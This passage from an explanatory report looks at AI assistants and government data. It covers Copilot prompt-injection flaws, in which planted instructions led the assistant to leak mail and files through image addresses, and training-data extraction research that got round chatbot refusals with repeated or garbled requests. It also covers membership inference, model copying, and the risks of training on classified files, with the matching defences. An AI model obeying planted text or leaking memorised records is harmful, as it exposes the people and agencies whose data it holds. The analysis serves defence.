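Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. This is convenient for an agency with a small IT staff, but the agency must wait for Microsoft to act. Ravia writes that, to Aim's knowledge, no setting available to administrators would have prevented the attack. Gruss, however, told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk, which might imply that some other configuration was safer.

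Attackers probably did not use EchoLeak, at least not widely, though the attack left victims so little to notice that a firmer conclusion would be rash. Microsoft thanked Aim for reporting the problem "so it could be addressed before our customers were impacted". Its advisory said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also recorded exploitation as "none" three days after the disclosure. Microsoft runs the service and is best placed to look for misuse, though it would also prefer to find none. Aim has the opposite incentive because it sells protection against such attacks, but it also knew of no affected customer.

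### Everything the employee may read

Copilot can retrieve what its user has permission to open, and many employees can open far more than they need. A caseworker at the benefits agency may handle 300 claims a year, but the agency might let every caseworker open all two million, because staff cover for one another and claimants move house. Mistakes give employees even more access. A manager who wants two colleagues to see a list of fraud investigations may share it with the whole agency because that is quicker, and then forget about it.

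Before the agency had an assistant, most of these files were safe in practice because nobody knew they existed. An assistant that searches by subject can find the list of investigations for someone who has never heard of it. This helps a curious employee, and also an attacker who can plant instructions in that employee's email. Senior officials and their private secretaries tend to have even wider access, and their addresses are often public or easy to guess.

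Work by the security firm Varonis shows how an attacker could use this reach. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes SearchLeak, a flaw in Copilot's search tool for organisations, which became public in June 2026. The employee had to click once on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link carried a request written by the attacker, so Copilot searched the employee's mail and files and put what it found into the address of an image. Microsoft's Bing search engine, which was on the list of approved sites, then fetched that address. EchoLeak had used Teams in much the same way.

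SearchLeak's most urgent targets were sign-in codes and password-reset links, which stay valid for some minutes after they arrive. An attacker who obtained one might get into a system that Copilot could not reach. SearchLeak's severity score was only 6.5 because the attack needed a click. Microsoft said it had no evidence of malicious use.

Varonis had already found a similar flaw, Reprompt, in the consumer version of Copilot. In August 2026 Microsoft patched another flaw, which affected both the consumer and office versions, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary.

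Microsoft usually took months to fix these flaws. It fixed the one from February 2024 that July. Reprompt took from August 2025 to January 2026, about as long as EchoLeak. Meanwhile, customers kept using the product, normally without knowing about the problem. Security researchers found all these flaws, which is somewhat reassuring, but a foreign intelligence service that found one would not publish it.

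### What each defence leaves open

Willison calls the three things that such a theft requires the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. An agency can try to remove any of them.

Limiting access to private data is the most dependable measure because it limits the damage even when an attack succeeds. If each caseworker can open only current claims, a planted instruction can expose only those claims. Limiting access doesn't prevent the attack, however, and some employees need wide access. It is also tedious, since somebody has to go through years of shared folders and decide who still needs each one.

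Agencies can also block the assistant from using certain documents that the employee may open. In Microsoft's products, an administrator can do this with a confidentiality label and a rule that bars Copilot from using anything with that label. The rule failed in early 2026. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* reports that customers began complaining on 21 January that Copilot was summarising labelled emails, and that Microsoft began to roll out a fix in early February. The fault affected the Sent and Draft folders but not inboxes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test of the repaired version with a labelled email about an invented project. Copilot replied that it had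 found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents.

No attacker was involved in this fault. Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had seen information they were not already authorised to see, and rightly objects that this missed the purpose of the labels. An employee may be entitled to read a confidential email, but once Copilot retrieves it, any instruction that an attacker has planted in another document can also act on the text. The label is meant to prevent this, so for some weeks an agency that relied on it had less protection than it believed.

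Filtering tries to keep hostile text away from the model. A filter stops crude attempts cheaply, but it has to succeed every time. Suppose a filter catches 99% of malicious emails and an attacker sends 100 of them, each worded differently. If the filter's chance of catching each one is independent of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The attacker's real chances may be better than this, because anyone can buy a subscription to a commercial assistant and practise on it until an email gets through. This is one of the disadvantages of using the same product as everyone else.

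Separating trusted from untrusted content addresses the cause more directly. Reddy and Gujral suggest marking outside text and instructing the model never to obey it, but the model may still obey it. They also propose a stricter arrangement, where the assistant answers from internal sources unless the user asks for outside ones. This would suit an office that mostly works on its own documents, but an assistant that ignored outside text would be of little use to a benefits agency, whose staff constantly read letters, payslips and medical reports from strangers.

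Such an agency could instead follow another of their suggestions and keep material from different people separate. The assistant would read a claimant's letter with access only to that claimant's file. A planted instruction could then leak only information about the person who sent it. This separation would make it hard to answer questions that span many files, such as whether one employer's name appears on a suspicious number of payslips.

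Reddy and Gujral expect that strict limits on which outside addresses the assistant's answers can contact would block an automatic leak, even after the model has followed a planted instruction. They ran no experiments, so this is a judgement, and EchoLeak and SearchLeak both show how one overlooked service on an approved list can defeat such limits. Even a perfect block would leave the assistant's answers open to manipulation. A planted line in a medical letter could still lead it to recommend approval without any data leaving the agency.

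An agency can also require a person to approve anything unusual, such as a request to an outside site. This helps if such requests are rare, because people who see 20 a day will soon approve them without reading them.

### Contracting files in the public ChatGPT

All these defences only protect documents inside a system the agency controls, but an employee can upload them to a chatbot run by someone else. In January 2026 Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of CISA, the agency responsible for defending US civilian government networks, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer.

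Politico relied on four unnamed officials at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), to which CISA belongs, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026). The documents were not classified but were marked "for official use only". The department blocked ChatGPT for most employees, and Gottumukkala had asked for an exception soon after he arrived in May. One of the officials said security sensors had raised several alerts in the first week of August alone. The department then reviewed whether the uploads had done any harm, but its conclusions are not public.

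CISA disputed part of this. According to Hansen's report in the trade publication MeriTalk, CISA spokeswoman Marci McCarthy said that Gottumukkala "was granted permission to use ChatGPT with DHS controls in place" and that his use was short and limited. CISA said he last used it in mid-July, which is inconsistent with alerts in August. In the published parts of its statement, CISA confirmed that he used ChatGPT but did not address what he uploaded.

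If Politico's account is right, an official with permission to use ChatGPT gave it documents that the government wanted to keep to itself. This leak involved no attack, since nobody deceived the chatbot or broke into anything, and ChatGPT worked as its makers intended. Any damage came from losing control of a copy, because OpenAI would have held the documents on its own systems, where the department could not decide who had access to them or how long they stayed.

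The remedies therefore differ too. CISA blocks ChatGPT by default, and the department has its own chatbot, DHSChat, which keeps what employees type within federal networks. The block doesn't cover people who get exceptions, and senior people, who tend to have the most sensitive documents, are the most likely to get them. An internal chatbot gives employees much less reason to use outside ones, but if the department connected it to their mail and files, it would have to deal with prompt injection there.

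In February 2026, Senate Judiciary Committee chairman Grassley (2026) wrote to Gottumukkala asking for the documents, the review's findings and the reasons for the exception. He also asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI may use material from the public version of ChatGPT to improve its answers to other users. It is not known whether that happened here, and the department's controls may have prevented it. If OpenAI did train a model on the files, deleting the stored copies would not remove whatever the model had memorised.

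## Recovering training text from generative models

Researchers have recovered memorised web pages, novels and planted personal details by prompting language models. None of them attacked a government model, so the results apply to agencies only to the extent that agency records resemble the recovered text.

### Why a model stores exact passages

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. In training, it assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the true one more likely. The program is trying to reduce a quantity called the loss:

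loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃ + …)

Here p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first true token, p₂ to the second, and so on.

Suppose a decision letter from the imaginary benefits agency contains a five-digit claim number, with each digit a separate token. General knowledge of English doesn't help predict the number, so a model that has learned only general patterns gives each correct digit a probability of about 0.1. The five digits then add 5 × 2.30 = 11.5 to the loss. A model that has stored the number and gives each digit a probability of 0.99 adds only 0.05. If no rule produces the number, the model can reach the lower loss only by memorising it.

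Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that a model with the lowest possible loss would have memorised what follows every passage in its training data. A model can store a few passages exactly even when its average loss on training text is close to its loss on new text. Many people expected large models not to leak because this difference was small. For OpenAI's GPT-2, the loss on training text was only about 10% lower.

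The team generated a large amount of text with GPT-2 and picked out 1,800 samples that looked memorised, partly by checking which ones GPT-2 assigned a much higher probability than another model did. With OpenAI's help, they confirmed that more than 600 were exact copies of training text. One contained a person's name, address, email address, phone number and fax number. Some of the recovered text appeared in only one document, although a document can repeat the same string many times.

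In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured how repetition in the training data, model size and prompt length affect memorisation. They used GPT-Neo, a family of models with public training data, gave each model the start of a training passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the data, but often reproduced those that occurred hundreds of times. A model ten times larger reproduced 19 percentage points more of the test passages. The largest model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of the original, and 65% when given 450.

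These percentages are high because the researchers chose many repeated passages. They estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of its whole training set. GPT-2, which had trained on different data, completed only 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Most of what GPT-Neo reproduced was therefore probably memorised and not just easy to guess.

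### Books inside commercial chatbots

Chatbots are harder to test this way because their developers train them to answer users instead of continuing whatever text they receive. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr and colleagues got around this by asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. It eventually began producing other text, some of it copied from its training data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that the attack produced training text 150 times as often as normal use did. Training ChatGPT to act as an assistant had made the memorised text harder to extract but had not removed it.

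Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover much longer texts from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, but complied after the researchers tried many garbled versions of the request.

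The results for the first Harry Potter novel were:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The researchers counted only nearly exact matches of at least 100 words, which a model is very unlikely to produce by chance. As a check, they tried to recover a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and failed.

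The table does not reliably show which model is safest, because the researchers used different settings for each model and usually reported their best run. GPT-4.1 had also memorised more than the 4% reported for it. It stopped at the end of the first chapter, but the researchers recovered more text when they started again from later chapters and repeated refused requests.

Most of the other attempts recovered no more than 10% of a book. The researchers told the companies about the problem in September 2025, and the method still worked on some of the systems in December. Newer models may behave differently.

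Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce text that it memorised earlier, which matters when a supplier lets customers fine-tune its models. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT and then recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles from its original training data. Cooper disputes a larger claim, made in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), that fine-tuned models can reproduce up to 85–90% of some books.

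That study counted any match of five or more consecutive words, whereas researchers normally require about 37. It also gave the models detailed summaries of the target passages and pooled 100 attempts at each one. Under these conditions, five-word phrases such as "two cups on the table" (Cooper's example) can easily match by chance. Cooper's objection seems right, though he accepts that the study also recovered some genuine passages hundreds of words long.

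### Models fine-tuned on private records

An agency would worry more about a model revealing the records used to fine-tune it than about it revealing novels. Researchers can study this risk in a fairly controlled way by planting details in the training data. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) points out that, for most leading models, researchers can't be sure what the training data contained.

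In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the data for four small models. Each detail appeared between 1 and 50 times. They then gave each model the text that preceded a detail and checked whether the model's output contained it.

When details appeared ten times in the training data, the researchers recovered 88% of them from Gemma-2-2B and 64% from LLaMA-3.2-1B, but almost none from Gemma-3-1B. At 50 appearances, they recovered 62% from Gemma-3-1B and 46% from VaultGemma-1B, the most resistant of the four models. They also tested one set of 50 details at five levels of repetition on Gemma-2-2B, and recovered none of the details that appeared once, 36% of those that appeared five times and 90% of those that appeared ten times.

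Repetition only partly explains memorisation. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on student essays, invented job applications and real medical cases labelled with invented patient identifiers. They then asked for each diagnosis using the identifier alone, which a model could give reliably only if it had memorised the link. Models memorised more when the training set was smaller, when each training step changed the weights more, and when training continued after performance on new examples had stopped improving. Stopping at that point prevented much of the memorisation, but not all.

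In another test, the models had to produce a portal number for each job applicant. When a simple rule generated the numbers, the models learned the rule and memorised almost nothing, but when the rule was too complicated to learn, they memorised the numbers. They also tended to memorise unusual records among many ordinary ones. This is a problem for agencies because the details they most need to protect, such as account numbers and rare diagnoses, are often the ones that no general pattern predicts.

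### Finding out who was in the training data

In membership inference, the attacker gives each record x a score S(x), such as the probability that the model assigns to its text, and calls the record a member of the training set if the score is above some threshold t. Two rates describe how good the test is:

true positive rate = P(S(x) > t, if x was in the training data)

false positive rate = P(S(x) > t, if x was not in the training data)

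The test is informative if the first rate is higher than the second. Researchers often summarise a test by its average accuracy, but this can badly misrepresent the danger to individuals.

Suppose a police force trains a model on the files of 1,000 informants, and a criminal group can test 100,000 people, including all the informants. The table compares two invented tests.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
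| True positive rate | 60% | 2% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 0.01% |
| Correct answers on equal numbers of members and non-members | 60% | 51% |
| Informants flagged | 600 | 20 |
| Other people flagged | 39,600 | about 10 |
| Share of flagged people who are informants | 1.5% | 67% |

Test B is the greater security threat, even though Test A is right more often on average. Only 1.5% of the people Test A flags are informants, so it is nearly useless to the group. Test B is barely better than a coin toss on average and misses 980 informants, but two thirds of the people it flags are informants.

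An audit of medical imaging models by Knolle and colleagues (2026), cited by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, found that the average attack barely beat chance. In some cases, however, the auditors could tell almost perfectly whether a patient's data had been used in training, and these patients came disproportionately from under-represented groups.

Learning that a record was in the training data does damage when its inclusion is secret, as with a list of suspects or informants. It reveals almost nothing if the model was trained on every taxpayer in a country. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the attacker must also already have the record to test. A criminal group would rarely have a copy of an informant's file, but a foreign embassy has its own messages. If the embassy found that one of them had been in an intelligence agency's training data, it would know that the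 agency had intercepted the message.

Commercial chatbots usually don't show users the probabilities that many of these tests rely on, which makes the attack harder, but someone who stole the model weights could calculate the probabilities.

An agency also can't use a membership test to find out which records an attacker could extract. In some of Noor and colleagues' runs, one such test distinguished training records from others almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance at predicting which training records the researchers could extract.

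### Copying the model itself

Model extraction copies a model's behaviour without necessarily recovering any of its training text. The attacker has to ask the model many questions, so operators can look for accounts whose questions seem designed to copy it.

Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) tested one such defence in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, a military communications conference paper from the defence company Thales and four German universities. When a single simulated account made all the requests, the defence flagged 46% of the malicious ones and raised no false alarms. When they spread the same number of requests over 400 accounts, it flagged none, because it judged each account separately and no account made enough requests to look suspicious.

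Pooling the requests from all accounts raised detection to 83%. When the simulated attackers then hid their requests among a much larger number of ordinary ones, about 99 of every 100 alarms were false, which is too many for a security team to handle.

Schwarzer and colleagues are concerned about military systems, but they attacked a small model that recognises handwritten digits. Their experiment shows a weakness in one kind of alarm, but not that anyone could copy a large language model or a military sensor this way. Getting 400 accounts would also be much harder on a closed military network than on a public website. The benefits agency's assistant is more exposed because a fraud ring could sign up many claimants.

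### From famous books to agency records

Neal Ziring, technical director of the Cybersecurity Directorate at the US National Security Agency (NSA), has warned agencies that attackers might query a model to learn about its behaviour or its training data. In remarks reported by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, he gave the example of an agency that had put great effort into a model and perhaps trained it on "highly sensitive data". The concern is reasonable, but the book experiments are weak evidence for how likely such extraction is.

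Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose famous books that another model was already known to have memorised. Such books tend to appear many times in data collected from the internet, in full and in quotations. The researchers failed to recover even the opening of one less famous novel, *The Duchess War*, from any of the four models. A police report that appears once in a large training set is probably even harder to recover than that novel.

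Many agency records, however, repeat information. A claimant who receives a letter every month for three years has 36 letters on file, all with the same name and address. Judging by Noor and colleagues' experiment, that much repetition would put many details at risk. The comparison is imperfect, because Noor and colleagues repeated the same surrounding text each time, while an agency's letters vary. They also used models far smaller than most commercial ones. Larger models memorised more in the GPT-Neo experiments, but Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent effect of size when they stopped fine-tuning at the best point.

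Fine-tuning sets are also usually much smaller than the original training data, and developers may train on them several times. Both tend to increase memorisation. An agency that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand case files may therefore face a greater risk than the supplier did with billions of web pages, even if no file appears twice.

Noor and colleagues knew the exact words that came before each phone number, whereas an outside attacker would have to guess them. Standard letters make this easier, and a name or reference number may sometimes be enough.

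An outsider also can't easily check the result. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, it wrote convincing scenes with the right characters, but none of the text counted as a match to the book. The researchers could compare the output with the novel. Someone who obtained the name of a supposed informant might have no way to tell a memorised name from an invented one. (Invented names could still get people hurt.)

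The risk also depends on who can query the model. Claimants can question a public assistant, but normally only cleared staff can question a model on a classified network. These restrictions and any filters on the supplier's servers no longer help if someone steals the weights. Cooper describes earlier work in which he and his colleagues recovered an entire Harry Potter novel from Llama 3.1 70B, a model that anyone can download.

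### Deduplication

The simplest defence is to remove repeated text before training. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises earlier research in which this substantially reduced extraction. Finding repeated passages takes fairly little computing for an agency with a small dataset, but a lot for one with hundreds of gigabytes of text.

Deduplication doesn't solve the problem of the 36 letters, because they are different documents that contain the same address. The agency would have to remove the address from the letters, or keep only one letter per claimant and lose examples that the model could have learned from. Passages that appear only a few times can also remain recoverable. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (Yash More, 2024) found that an attacker who combined several attacks could recover up to twice as much as with a single one, and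 that deduplication did not prevent this increase.

Another option is to train on rewritten or artificial records, but these may still reveal who was in the original data.

### Output filters

A filter can compare each answer with the training data and block close copies. An agency can add the filter after training because it doesn't change the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's filter against reciting copyrighted text interrupted some of Ahmed and colleagues' early attempts to recover training text, but they found a way around it.

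A filter that blocks every exact copy can still let through a paraphrase that reveals the same information. The statement that a claimant "was treated for depression in the spring" may match no sentence in the medical letter it came from. A stricter filter would catch more paraphrases, but it would also block legitimate answers, such as an exact quotation from the benefits rulebook. The filter also needs a searchable version of the records it protects, which gives the agency one more copy to guard.

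### Differential privacy

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the result of training. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. For any set of possible trained models R, the training method must satisfy:

P(training on D gives a model in R) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in R) + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ exchanged. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. Developers usually achieve this by limiting how much each example can affect each training step, then adding random noise.

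The definition also limits membership inference. For any record, the true positive rate can't exceed e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ. Noor and colleagues used ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001. With these values and test B's false positive rate of 0.01%, the limit is:

148.4 × 0.0001 + 0.00001 ≈ 1.5%

Test B could then find at most about 15 of the 1,000 informants on average, instead of 20. With ε = 1, the limit falls to about 0.03% of them, or less than one informant.

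In practice, the method protected the planted details much better than this guarantee requires. With ε = 5, Noor and colleagues recovered none of them in 9,600 attempts across four models, even when a detail appeared 50 times. They warn that stronger attacks might recover some. Capping each example's effect without adding noise was unreliable. It delayed extraction from some models, but for details that appeared 50 times, it raised the share recovered from Gemma-3-1B from 62% to 83%.

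The protection lowered accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 79% to 47% for LLaMA-3.2-1B, from 87% to 74% for Gemma-2-2B, and from 54% to 32% for VaultGemma-1B. The last figure is about what guessing would achieve with three possible answers. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also found that differential privacy removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning. They propose penalising a model when it predicts a token much better than a second model trained on the other half of the records. In their tests this nearly eliminated memorisation with little loss of performance, but it has no mathematical guarantee, and each model learns from only half the data.

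An agency that chooses differential privacy must also decide what counts as one record. If a claimant has 36 letters in the training data and the agency counts each letter as a record, the formal privacy limit applies to each letter and is much weaker for the claimant. To give the claimant the same protection, the agency needs to count all 36 letters as one record, which usually requires more noise and makes the model less accurate.

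The agency can't rely on its supplier to protect the data used for fine-tuning. VaultGemma's developers used differential privacy in its first training run, but that protected only the data from that run. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned the model without differential privacy, they could recover 46% of the details that appeared 50 times in the fine-tuning data.

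## The Pentagon's plan to train models on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing an unnamed defence official, reported that the US Defense Department was discussing plans to let AI companies train generative models on classified data. The models' weights would then contain some of the government's most closely guarded information.

The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a proposal for companies such as OpenAI or xAI to train military versions of their models. They would train a copy of each model in data centres accredited for secret work. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Before using any classified data, the Pentagon would test how well the models performed with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

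Because the companies would train a copy, ordinary ChatGPT customers would not be using a model that had learned military secrets. Who owns the data does not determine who would control the new weights, which a company's engineers might need to repair or update.

### From discussion to deployment

The Pentagon is "discussing plans" to let companies train on classified data, according to the text of The Decoder's article, though the headline describes a plan. Firmer news has since come about deployment, which means running a finished model on a classified network. In May the department agreed with seven AI companies to put their products on its secret and top-secret networks, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*, which relays a Reuters report. (ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* counts eight,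 probably because it includes Oracle.) Newer suppliers said approval for these networks now took less than three months, down from 18 or more.

The Defense Intelligence Agency has also put a language model called ChatDIA on a top-secret network, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC*. A model on such a network can read top-secret documents without having been trained on them.

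*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each agreed to build prototypes for the military, under contracts worth up to $200 million apiece. The prototypes became the basis of the tools now on classified networks. Many of the pages are heavily redacted, and the redacted text could include an agreement on training.

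In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described some of the department's newest models as "military-tuned". Those models run on GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified chatbot platform, so they were presumably tuned on unclassified material. None of this shows that a company has trained a generative model on classified data. However, the government would have good reasons to keep such training quiet, and it is in a hurry to adopt AI. In a June memo, the White House told defence and intelligence agencies to move faster, ExecutiveBiz reports.

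### Reading a secret and learning it

Suppose a secret report says that a foreign navy has moved two submarines to a port. An assistant can retrieve the report to answer a question, but its model retains nothing from the report once the system clears the session. The system must retrieve the report again to tell the next user about the submarines, and it can first check whether that user is allowed to see it.

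If a company trains the model on the report, whatever the model learns stays in the weights, which are shared by everyone who later uses the model. No access check takes place when the model draws on what it learned, because the user doesn't open the report itself.

American secrecy rules depend on documents. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, includes the rules for contractors with security clearances. Anyone who writes a new document from classified sources must copy the sources' markings onto it, list the sources, and apply the longest period of secrecy that any of them carries. ClearanceJobs' *What You Need to Know About Derivative Classification* (2020) gives the example of someone who summarises several documents and takes only a few sentences from a top-secret one. The whole summary is top secret until a security official decides otherwise.

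Weights can't carry markings this way. Training spreads what a model learns from one report across many weights, which also encode grammar, geography and other reports, so nobody can find the ones that hold the submarines' location and mark them secret.

An agency could treat the whole model as one new document. *Securing Sensitive AI*, a page from the technology contractor Everforth ECS, takes roughly this view, holding that models trained on sensitive data inherit the data's classification. By the logic of the summary example, a model trained on one top-secret report and a million public web pages would be top secret. Strictly, everything it wrote would be top secret too, even text with nothing sensitive in it. An officer who wanted to share an answer with an ally would need to know which reports had shaped it, and the model's weights hold no reliable record of that.

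A report is also much harder to remove from a trained model than from a library that an assistant searches. If an agency discovers that an informant invented something, it can delete the report from the library and the assistant will stop retrieving it. To remove the report from a trained model with confidence, the agency would usually have to retrain from a version that was not trained on it.

### The Iraq analyst and her assistant

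Intelligence agencies rely on compartmentalisation, which limits each person's access to the secrets their work requires. A top-secret clearance makes someone eligible to see top-secret material, but they also need a reason to see a particular file.

In *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, a Fortune article (German, 2026), former CIA analyst Brian Raymond says "compartmentalization goes out the window" if an AI assistant is trained on all the agency's files. An analyst who works on Iraq should not see reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology, but she could ask such an assistant for the real names of the agency's sources in some part of Asia.

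Getting a source's real name out of a model would probably be harder than the example suggests. A careful agency would leave files of real names out of the training data, and the extraction experiments described earlier suggest that a model is unlikely to reproduce a detail it has seen only once. The model might also invent a name. But reports that never name a source can still describe which meetings he attended and what he had access to, which may be enough to identify him.

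Nobody breaks into anything in Raymond's example. The analyst has a clearance, an account and a legitimate reason to use the assistant, whereas an outsider would first have to get into a classified network. Colleagues also ask far more questions than any intruder could. Suppose that 10,000 analysts each ask 20 questions a working day, and that one answer in 100,000 reveals something its reader should not know:

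10,000 × 20 ÷ 100,000 = 2 leaks a day

These figures are invented, but they show how a model that almost never leaks could still breach compartments about 500 times in a working year. Most of those leaks would be accidents. Because a leaked sentence would have no marking, the analyst might not realise that it came from another compartment, and she might copy it into a report for people with even less right to see it.

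A few of the 10,000 might be working for another country. Compartments exist partly to limit what one traitor can give away. With an assistant trained on everything, a traitor on the Iraq desk could try to learn about China without asking a colleague for a file or opening one that an audit would flag. The agency could record every question, but its reviewers would need access to the secrets about China to recognise them in the answers.

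### Facts that are more secret together

Some information becomes sensitive only when combined. Suppose an army unit orders 200 sets of Arctic clothing, 200 of its soldiers finish a Norwegian course in March, and a supply office books a charter flight to northern Norway for April. Each fact might be in an unclassified file, but together they reveal a deployment.

Security officials have long dealt with this problem for databases. A post on a Canisius University blog notes that the people who maintain military data sources watch for information from which someone could deduce a classified fact. The work grows quickly with the number of documents. An official who reviews 1,000 reports one at a time has 1,000 decisions to make, but the number of possible pairs is:

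1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500

That leaves out groups of three, such as the clothing, the course and the flight. No office can review all these combinations, so agencies rely partly on few people seeing enough files to put the pieces together.

A model trained on all the files could remove that protection. If a user asked which units are likely to go abroad in spring, the model might name the right ones without repeating a line from any document. The Mack Institute, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, points out that a model may base its answers on classified training data even when it doesn't recite that data.

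Finding such connections is also an intelligence analyst's job, so an agency would want a model that is good at it. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls the problem "kind of a Catch-22" in German's article. A model can't do the job without learning more than is safe.

### Three ways to build the assistant

An agency could keep its secrets in libraries with access controls, train a separate model for each compartment, or train one model on everything.

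| Design | Usefulness | Leakage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from permissioned libraries | Good at finding and summarising particular reports, weaker on patterns spread over thousands of them | Limited to what each user may open, if the permissions are right | Sorting and labelling documents, and running a search index |
| A separate model for each compartment | Learns one subject's jargon and patterns, but misses links to other subjects | Mostly among people already cleared for that compartment | Training, testing and updating many models |
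| One model trained on everything | Best at finding links between subjects | Any user might learn something from any compartment | One large training programme, and strict limits on who may use the result |

In German's example of retrieval, the Iraq analyst asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf. The system searches only a library of documents that she has clearance to see, and a commercial model on secure servers generates an answer from the results. Such systems often delete the question and the answer when the session ends. If she asks about China, the system finds nothing, because the library holds no classified documents on China and the model has never trained on any.

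The main advantage of retrieval is that ordinary software filters out documents the analyst isn't allowed to see before the model receives anything. A cleverly worded prompt can't extract a report from a model that was neither given the report nor trained on it.

Retrieval still depends on accurate permissions, which Microsoft's customers have found hard to maintain in their own files. Intelligence agencies also collect a great deal of text written by their adversaries. A foreign officer who suspects that the Americans read his messages could add a line meant for an AI model. A closed network would make it hard to extract data this way, but the line might still distort the answer an analyst receives. Retrieval also doesn't prevent aggregation, because an assistant can gather 20 reports that the analyst was allowed to read but would never have thought to compare.

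Several of the people who recommend retrieval also sell it. Raymond runs Unstructured, which converts agencies' files into a form that these systems can search. Nicolas Chaillan, who told German that the market was worth about $2 billion, founded Ask Sage, which sells an interface for querying restricted data. Another company bought Ask Sage for $250 million, and Chaillan has since left. A third firm in German's article, Arize AI, sells tools for testing such systems. Their financial interest is a reason to discount claims about how well the products work, but Harding, a think-tank researcher, describes the same dilemma. The central argument also doesn't depend on anyone's word, because a retrieval system can check a user's clearance before releasing a document, which is impossible for model weights alone.

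However, retrieval is a poor substitute for some kinds of training. Giving a manual to a model that has seen few radar images won't make it good at interpreting them, but training it on thousands of labelled examples might help a great deal. That may be why the department mentioned satellite images as its first test.

A separate model for each compartment would keep some of this benefit. A model trained only on files about Iraq could not reveal much about China, and its users would already have access to its subject. Open models make this easier. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* notes that Nvidia's Nemotron models, which the May agreements cover, can be modified for particular defence uses.

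The difficulty is that many people work in several compartments. If an agency has ten and wants a model for every possible combination, it needs:

2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 models

Few of those combinations would have any users, so the real number would be smaller. The agency could give an analyst three models for her three compartments and let her combine the answers herself, but she would miss the connections that only a model trained on all three would find. Small training sets also tend to increase memorisation, although a leak inside a compartment does less harm.

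A single model trained on data from every compartment would be the most capable and the hardest to use lawfully. If it counts as a document drawn from all those compartments, only people with access to all of them may use it, and few people at an agency have that access. To justify the expense, the agency would have to let other people use the model and rely on it not to reveal information they aren't authorized to see.

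A sensible compromise might be to train a model on older or less sensitive reports, so that it learns the jargon and formats, and to keep current secrets in the libraries. Someone would still have to judge what those reports reveal when combined.

### Models that enforce clearances

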